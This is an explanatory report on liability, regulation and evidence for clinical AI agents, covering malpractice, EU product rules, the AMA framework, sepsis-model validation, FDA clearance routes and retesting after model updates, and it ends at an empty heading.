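Malpractice is professional negligence. As *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* explains, the patient must show that the clinician departed from the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would use in similar circumstances.

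Agents make "similar circumstances" hard to define. A competent clinician would probably look for outside results when handling one renewal by hand, but might not when given a minute per renewal. A court would have to decide which situation is the right comparison.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether following the AI protects a clinician. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in US law, in which physicians can be liable both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that following the AI looks legally safer. That may change as agents become common, because the standard of care may come to include using AI, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes. Japan has a simpler rule. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a 2018 government notice defines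 AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician. The article questions whether that rule still fits, now that AI has more influence on clinical decisions.

Under strict product liability, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes this as one way to hold the company behind an autonomous system liable, because a patient can't sue the system itself.

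But US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. If it is, a wrong output still doesn't prove a defect, because even a well-designed agent will sometimes be wrong. The patient's lawyers would probably have to show that a safer design was available. Here, a simple rule rejecting any potassium result taken before the patient started their newest drug would have stopped the renewal. Agents also change after sale. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* notes that the algorithm that causes harm often differs from the original, so a facility that customised it may also be responsible.

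A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that the institution's responsibility may be central when it introduces AI without enough validation, training, staffing or monitoring. The missing retest and the quota of 60 renewals an hour are both examples. But few accepted standards exist for running agents, so a hospital can argue that its quota was reasonable if its competitors set the same one.

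Suing a hospital under product liability may not make the patient's case easier. In a 2024 Alabama case about a contaminated infusion, which did not involve AI, the state's supreme court allowed a product claim against a hospital. The patient's husband still had to prove a breach of the standard of care (Bloomberg Law, *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital*, 2024).

### Should liability follow autonomy?

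*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* sets out one proposal, which bases liability on the tool's autonomy. The developer would be liable when an autonomous tool causes harm despite correct use, and the clinician would be liable when the tool only assists.

The rule works well at the extremes. If the agent renews prescriptions with no clinician involved, there is no clinician's decision to judge. If it only displays blood-pressure readings, the clinician clearly makes the decision. The lisinopril agent is harder to classify because it is nominally assistive, with a clinician approving every order, but at 60 approvals an hour the agent decides most cases in practice. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that people dispute this boundary in real care. A vendor could also avoid liability under the rule by adding an approval button.

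*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, recommends dividing liability among users, implementers and developers according to the oversight a tool needs, each party's role and the possible harm, rather than by a standard formula. This is fairer in a case like this one, but it makes liability harder to predict and therefore to insure.

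### What courts have decided

The closest case is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson's estate sued a clinic, two physicians and a company that supplied a heart-screening program. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

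According to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the negligence claim against HeartWise failed for more than one reason. The court separately considered a fraud claim, which depended on whether Joshua Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its program. A licence that leaves decisions to doctors may therefore help a vendor against a negligence claim but not against a fraud claim about its marketing.

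In a more recent case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and families accuse the insurer of using an algorithm to end payment for care that physicians had recommended. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the accusations were true.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. These two cases give that view only limited support, and neither involved an agent that placed a medical order.

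### Contracts and insurance

A vendor's contract may disclaim any promise that the agent is accurate, cap what the vendor pays, or require the hospital to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses if a patient sues. Suppose a court awards an injured patient $2 million and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the vendor, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the clinician. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor in full, it pays the vendor's $1.2 million share as well as its own $600,000, for a total of $1.8 million.

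Such a clause gives the vendor less financial reason to restore the date check. Vendors can reasonably argue for some limit, because they can't control how many renewals a hospital makes its clinicians approve. An indemnity for losses caused by the hospital's staffing would address that concern without covering the vendor's own defects.

Contracts mainly settle who pays among the companies and clinicians that sign them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* stresses that contracts can't erase duties imposed by law or professional ethics. They can still leave clinicians with risks they didn't notice. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) criticises vendors whose terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, and calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification" from the vendor.

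A favourable contract is worth little if the vendor can't pay. A start-up with $300,000 in the bank cannot cover a $1.2 million share of damages without insurance. The hospital therefore needs proof that the vendor's policy covers injuries caused by the agent. It should also ask its own insurer and its clinicians' insurers whether their policies cover these injuries, especially when they result from orders that no clinician reviewed.

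### The new European rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in patients' favour. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive defines software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a patient might have a claim against the model developer as well as the vendor. The vendor remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A hospital that substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient.

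The rules on evidence may matter even more, because the companies hold most of the information about how an agent works. A patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

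In the lisinopril case, the patient could ask a court to order the vendor to disclose its record of the model switch and any tests that followed. The order would cover only evidence the vendor has, so if nobody tested the model after the switch, there would be no results to disclose. The directive covers only defective products, so whether the clinician or the hospital was negligent would still depend on national law.

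### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a liability framework on 29 October 2026 that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) gives the main reason, which is that physicians shouldn't have to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when they don't control much of its development and deployment. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

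In November the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. As Bettelheim reports, it wants legal protection for physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

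The protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the vendor instructs clinicians to verify every laboratory value in the full chart, a clinician who relied on the agent's summary did not use it as intended and could lose the protection. A law would need to account for whether the intended use was realistic under the hospital's actual workload.

The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, and other groups have interests of their own. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. That argument is good for hidden flaws in a model but weaker in this case, because the hospital could have tested how the agent handled an outdated potassium result without seeing inside the model.

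AdvaMed, which represents device makers, addresses regulation more than liability. It wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and it opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that don't reflect a product's actual risk. Less monitoring would produce less evidence for deciding who was at fault.

### Can a clinician be to blame for an error nobody could catch?

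The argument for protecting clinicians is that they should be blamed only for harm they had a fair chance to prevent. The AMA gives the example of a physician who may be unable to verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. In a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), one clinician wrote that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

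Clinicians could refuse to approve orders they haven't checked, and patients reasonably assume that an approved order has been checked. But a clinician whose employer requires the agent and sets a quota may be unable to refuse without risking their job. In that case, much of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

Giving clinicians complete immunity would go too far because it could make them less careful. In the earlier example, if reviewers caught 40% of harmful renewals instead of 60% once they couldn't be sued, the number that harmed patients would rise from 80 to 120 per 10,000 renewals. Immunity could also leave the patient without compensation unless the vendor or hospital took on the liability.

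A better rule would depend on the error. A clinician who approves a visible tenfold overdose should be held responsible, even on a busy day, but not one who misses a newer outside result that the agent never displayed, if competent colleagues with the same time and information would usually have missed it too. The hospital can measure how often reviewers catch each kind of error by planting examples before launch. If they catch 95% of overdoses but only 10% of outdated results, the hospital knows that their approval offers little protection against the second error, and it would be responsible for the decision to launch anyway.

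This is close to the existing malpractice standard, provided courts count workload among the "similar circumstances". Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a finding by Habli and others that nobody involved in AI-assisted care robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability. Strict product liability can still make a company compensate the patient, even if nobody behaved badly.

### What to settle before launch

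*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, found that legal liability, clinical responsibility, hospital governance and vendors' obligations are all poorly specified. In one study it covers, nobody had settled responsibility early, and it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

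The parties can settle much of this in writing before the agent treats anyone:

| Before launch | What it would establish about the lisinopril order |
|---|---|
| Name who approves each change of model | Who let the new model run without a retest |
| Name who sets and reviews clinicians' workload | Who chose 60 renewals an hour |
| Agree on indemnities, caps and proof of insurance | Who pays, and whether they can |
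| Require dated version records from every supplier | Which change removed the date check |
| Set deadlines for reporting incidents to each other | Whether the vendor already knew of the fault from another hospital |
| Guarantee access to an unaltered audit trail | What the agent retrieved and what the clinician saw |

The version records have to cover the whole chain, from the model developer to the hospital. If the developer changes a model without changing its name, the vendor's records may show the same version before and after the fault appeared. Hospitals also need to report incidents to the vendor, and the vendor needs to tell them when other hospitals have reported the same problem, since only the vendor can see the reports from all of them.

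The hospital can test these arrangements by asking lawyers for each party (the hospital, the vendor and their insurers) who would investigate the lisinopril case, who would tell the patient and who would pay. If each insurer expects the other to pay, the parties should resolve that before the agent renews its first prescription.

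## Does the evidence still hold in another hospital or after a model update?

Not automatically. A test result describes one version of an agent in one setting. It is weak evidence about another hospital or a later version until someone repeats at least part of the test. Six things shape the renewal agent's results, and any of them can change while the others stay the same:

- **Model version.** The developer may replace the model with a newer one.
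- **Instructions.** The vendor may edit a sentence to reduce unnecessary escalations and lose some necessary ones too.
- **Tools.** An updated interaction checker may return its warnings in a format that the agent overlooks.
- **Record system.** Another hospital may keep outside prescriptions as scanned pages that the agent can't search.
- **Staff.** Reviewers may have five minutes for each renewal at one clinic and 30 seconds at another.
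- **Patients.** A kidney clinic has far more patients for whom lisinopril needs care than a student health centre.

### One sepsis model, many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of EHR software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It is a prediction model, not an agent, but hundreds of US hospitals have used it, so it shows how much results can change from one hospital to another.

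Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63 (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*). The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals (Michigan Medicine, *Popular sepsis prediction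 tool less accurate than claimed*).

Later studies confirmed that the model's performance depended on the hospital. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 patients or visits and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between results.

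In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare the sites fairly, the study set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

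| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model outperformed the old one at every site, but a hospital still couldn't rely on another's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

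The last row shows how an ordinary difference in routine can limit a model. The model can't score a patient reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before their blood count was done. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

The result also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge the model once per patient, although it produces a new score every few minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. A hospital that tests a tool locally should therefore count alerts the way its staff will receive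 them.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients, silence repeated alerts and plan how staff will deal with false alerts. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya that local validation is consistent with the company's guidance to customers. But more than 100 organisations were using the original model when Wong and colleagues wrote. Their study measured only prediction, so it can't show whether the revised model saves lives.

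### When a model depends on clinicians' suspicions

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital because the records there contain fewer signs of what clinicians already suspect. For example, a physician who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record. A model that uses these orders may predict sepsis well, but only after a clinician has suspected it.

Yang and colleagues cite a test of this on the first Epic model. Its AUROC was 0.62 when researchers used every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded scores from after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Losing clues about staff's plans may not explain the whole drop, because excluding those scores also changes the mix of patients. The revised model did much better on a similar test, with its AUROC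 falling by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four sites.

Checking dates will not reveal this problem, because the antibiotic order was already in the record when the model made its prediction. It therefore differs from leakage, in which a test gives the model information from the future. Yang and colleagues want developers to establish before deployment whether the information behind a model's performance is available when staff most need help, and whether anyone has validated the model where that information differs. They recommend running the model silently on the new hospital's data connections, which also reveals delays and missing data.

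The paper is about prediction models, but the same thing could happen to an agent. Suppose the potassium agent hands over patients with poor kidney function mainly because physicians have written "kidney disease" in their notes. It would appear safe in a hospital with thorough notes but be dangerous in one without them. Testers can check for this by deleting the phrase from a test record, leaving the abnormal kidney result in place, and seeing whether the agent still hands over the patient.

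### Seven versions of the same agent

In the Hyperscribe study by Shah and colleagues, the developer changed the agent but kept the test the same. Hyperscribe listens to a patient's visit and turns the conversation into structured entries in the electronic health record (EHR), such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Canvas Medical makes both the agent and the EHR it works in.

The test consists of 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. For each case, two clinicians independently compared several of Hyperscribe's notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a scoring guide listing what a good note for that visit should contain. The researchers accepted a guide only if the best note outscored the worst every time a language model used the guide to score them. Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 guides the study used.

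Each new version of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, and the language model scored them:

| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting point) | 84.0% | 54% |
| 2 | New instructions and safeguards | 83.9% | 51% |
| 3 | Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50% |
| 4 | New way of detecting what to record | 83.3% | 59% |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81% |
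| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81% |
| 7 | Shorter instructions | 94.3% | 80% |

Three rounds of engineering barely changed Hyperscribe's median score, but it rose by 11 points when Canvas Medical switched to newer foundation models, the general-purpose language models on which the agent runs. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from a part that other companies control. An update to that part could also make an agent worse, and without a fixed test the developer might learn of it only from complaints.

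The clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, including training, or about 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. Running and scoring each further version costs about $3,600, so a developer that has paid for the clinicians' time once can afford to repeat the test after every significant change.

The study has important limits as evidence of safety. Canvas Medical paid for the clinicians' work, and the study's authors included several of those clinicians as well as company employees and contractors. The scores measure the quality of notes, not harm to patients. The clinicians also found it especially hard to write scoring criteria for treatment plans, including medication changes, and a bad treatment plan can do more harm than a poorly written summary.

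Some problems appeared only in use. Clinicians at practices using Hyperscribe sent in 107 comments over three months. Of these, 22 concerned workflow and controls, such as being unable to stop a paused recording, which the scoring guides couldn't detect. The study's examples of unresolved problems also include "cross-patient data contamination", with an unclear cause. One such error could matter more than an 11-point rise in the median. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, which is encouraging, but users chose what to send in, so this share is not an error rate.

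### Declaring changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally must review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. An optional predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the agency each time. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

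A plan has three parts, which FDA staff set out in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- A description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites.
- A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the performance test with its pass criteria, and the way the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

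The staff gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers in live images. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to work faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to users. If the manufacturer wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that change. The ordinary rules would also apply if the faster version failed the accuracy test.

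The approach suits some changes to agents. For example, the vendor of the renewal agent could declare that it will move to newer versions of the same language model. The protocol could require each new version to process 2,000 saved requests without placing an order for the wrong patient or missing more escalations than the current version does. Allowing the agent to start drugs as well as renew them would probably fall outside the plan, since the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use.

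The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and it is less clear whether a new language model is specific enough. Retraining an image detector for speed has a fairly narrow purpose, while a new language model could alter how an agent handles any request. A demanding test can partly make up for a vague description of the change, but only for the kinds of request it includes.

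A plan also depends on the manufacturer knowing that something has changed. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it asked how manufacturers should detect updates that another company makes to the underlying model. Contracts and technical controls are two possibilities, according to Covington. The FDA also holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, so the model developer's test results wouldn't be enough.

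Performance can fall even if the device stays the same. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules call for retesting after a design change, but a generative system may drift without a design change. A plan for the manufacturer's changes also doesn't cover changes a hospital makes, such as replacing its laboratory software or halving the time for review.

The discussion paper therefore considers repeating benchmarks regularly, having clinicians review sampled outputs and monitoring for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz reports that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. For an agent that can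 place orders, this approach is reasonable only if the monitoring would detect harm quickly.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA states that its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. To handle frequent updates, PHTI has instead proposed validating a system's principles rather than each version.

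### Monitoring across hospitals

A single hospital may see too few cases to notice a slow decline or a rare fault. In November 2026 ECRI, a US non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but its chief executive gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), so the project is still a plan and cannot yet provide evidence.

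ECRI has also opened its existing reporting network to problems with AI and has begun to receive reports. However, people can only report the errors they notice. A nurse may report an agent that orders ten times the correct dose, but a missed drug interaction can go unnoticed. To find unnoticed errors, clinicians have to check a random sample of the agent's actions. The hospitals would also need to define an error in the same way, or they would repeat the dispute over what counts as sepsis.

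Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. Health Data Management adds that someone needs to be responsible for deciding when it is safe to restart it. The decision to restart an agent should depend on repeating the test that would have exposed the fault.

### Which changes call for which tests

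Repeating every test after every edit would be too slow, and repeating none would leave the hospital relying on evidence about a system it no longer has. A hospital could match the tests to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All saved cases, several times each; escalation tests; the test of reviewers with planted errors |
| Edited instructions | Saved cases for the affected task, a sample of the others, and escalation tests |
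| New tool or wider permissions | Permission, stop and undo tests; for a new kind of action, the full sequence from benchmark to silent trial |
| New record system or data connection | Every kind of read and write in a test copy, the audit trail test and a short silent trial |
| New hospital or ward | Permission and escalation tests under local rules, a silent trial, the test of reviewers and an incident drill |
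| New reviewers or a heavier workload | The test of reviewers, under the new conditions |
| New patient group or guideline | Saved cases updated by clinicians, with separate results for the group affected |
| No known change | Saved cases on a fixed schedule, and clinicians' review of a random sample of real actions |

When the model changes, the hospital should test the reviewers again, because the new model may make different mistakes that they miss. It doesn't need to repeat the permission tests that bypass the model if the software that enforces the limits is the same. The hospital should also withhold some saved cases from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the agent to pass them.

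Randomised trials take too long to repeat for every version of an agent, but an old trial can still be useful if the new version makes nearly the same decisions. The hospital can run both versions on the same saved requests. If the two versions decide differently for a share *d* of patients, their rates of harm can differ by at most *d*, because everyone else would receive the same care. This assumes that the saved requests resemble current ones and that the reviewers behave as before.

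The share of requests on which the old and new versions differ limits how much the update could raise the harm rate, but this limit is too loose to rule out rare harms. If the versions differ on 40 of 1,000 requests, the harm rate could in theory rise by 4 percentage points. Clinicians can read those 40 cases and judge which decision was safer in each. The hospital should also run the old version twice on the same requests, since an agent can give different answers to the same request. If those two runs differ on 35 of the 1,000 requests, the update has probably changed little, but if they differ on only two, the update caused most of the 40 differences.

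## What evidence does the law require before a clinical agent is used?

The evidence the law requires depends mainly on what the maker says the agent is for. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an agent that decides on treatment without a clinician is normally a medical device, and its maker needs evidence before selling it. That evidence doesn't have to include a trial showing that patients do better. An agent that only drafts text for a clinician may not need a regulator's review.

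### When US law treats software as a device

The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, which broadly means that the maker intends them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software for administrative support, healthy lifestyles, keeping patient records, and transferring or displaying data. Because the test applies to each function, the FDA may have authority over only part of a product. For example, it has no authority over the renewal agent's appointment booking but may have authority over the agent's choice of dose.

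The same law exempts some clinical decision support, provided it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a bulletin from another law firm, Hooper Lundy, set out parts of the wording. Applied to the renewal agent, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | Agent advises a clinician | Agent sends the order itself |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Met | Met |
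| It displays or analyses medical information about a patient | Met | Met |
| It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional | Met | Not met |
| The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation | Met, if the agent shows its evidence | Not met |

Under the fourth condition, the maker must not intend clinicians to "rely primarily" on the software's recommendation, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors clinicians catch. A hospital can still set a pace, such as the 60 renewals an hour mentioned earlier, that leaves no time for careful review.

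The FDA's guidance on this exemption isn't binding, but it indicates when the agency is likely to act. Under the January 2026 version, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, Hooper Lundy notes, exempt software had to offer a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The renewal agent therefore no longer needs to show an artificial alternative beside "renew lisinopril 10 mg."

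The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers. An agent that advises a physician to stop a patient's lisinopril may therefore be exempt, but one that gives the patient the same advice is probably a device.

A day after issuing the new guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. That document advised makers to show that the software's output relates to the patient's condition, that the software computes it correctly, and that the output is useful for the intended patients. Makers can still follow those steps, but the FDA no longer recommends them in a document of its own.

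### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions.

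A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval based on clinical evidence.

Few AI devices have taken the stricter routes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices listed up to 2023 and found that 668 had come through 510(k) and three through premarket approval. Only six had a reported randomised trial. A narrower review, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that 22.8% of the devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

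### Has the FDA authorised an agent?

The FDA has cleared at least one device with a component called an agent, but that component doesn't choose the treatment. The device, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms to the "UpDoc Agent" by voice or text, and separate software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

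UpDoc's role resembles supervised autonomy on the four-level scale described earlier, because patients change their dose without a clinician approving each change. But it operates within strict limits, and if a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission, as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a conversational interface. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The FDA relied instead on documentation of how the company had tested the software and managed its risks, and on usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The clearance includes a change control plan that requires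 the dose calculation to stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

This is reasonable evidence that the calculator follows the clinician's plan, but it is less informative about the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, identifies the main risk as the language model extracting the wrong facts. If a patient says "113" and the agent records "130", a calculator that works correctly will still base the dose on the wrong reading.

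It is harder to establish whether UpDoc was the first authorised device with a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 the clearance of what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The FDA's public documents on UpDoc do not name a language model, and Innolitics could not tell whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Neither reading would mean that the FDA had authorised a language model to decide on treatment by itself.

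The Congressional Research Service also mentions RecovryAI, a patient-facing application that received a breakthrough designation in March 2026. That designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and a faster review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product.

### What clearance does and does not certify

A 510(k) clearance lets a maker sell a device for its stated use because the FDA found it equivalent to an earlier one. In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA (2025) says this finding doesn't mean the device complies with the other laws that apply to it. The FDA also cites a misbranding rule that bars companies from presenting clearance as official approval of their products. A hospital that buys a cleared agent still doesn't know whether the agent works with the hospital's own records and staff, or whether patients benefit.

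Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to measure how much evidence stands behind these authorisations. They took every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025 and looked for linked trials and publications:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked trial registered as prospective | 34 | 2.5% |
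| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial's main outcome counted as patient-centred if it was something like death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

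The figure of three may be too low, because the search could have missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials mainly by collecting registry numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. A company writes its summary before clearance, so a trial that starts later won't be in it. Some summaries were not available in full, and the search did not systematically cover unregistered studies. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, using device names and outcome terms. This may have caught some of the missing studies, but not those that describe a product under another name.

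A search of FDA summaries can miss trials relevant to a device. UpDoc is an example, although it was cleared too late to be in the analysis. Its FDA summary lists no clinical study, but Innolitics traces the product to a registered randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based AI for managing insulin, published in 2023. The trial tested an earlier system, so it is only indirect evidence about the device on sale.

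The paper also has an error in the other direction, because it describes all 34 trials as prospective although its own breakdown of study designs classifies four as retrospective. The 691-device review, which counted both registered and unregistered studies, found prospectively collected data for 49 devices, or about 7%. The two reviews cover different periods and use different definitions, so the true share is uncertain, but both suggest that prospective evidence is uncommon.

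Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of ordinary devices, which often reach the market through the same route with little trial evidence, so their results don't show that the FDA treats AI more leniently. They didn't record how autonomous each device was either. Since 78% of the devices are for radiology, the percentages are weak evidence about agents that place orders.

### Where the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules

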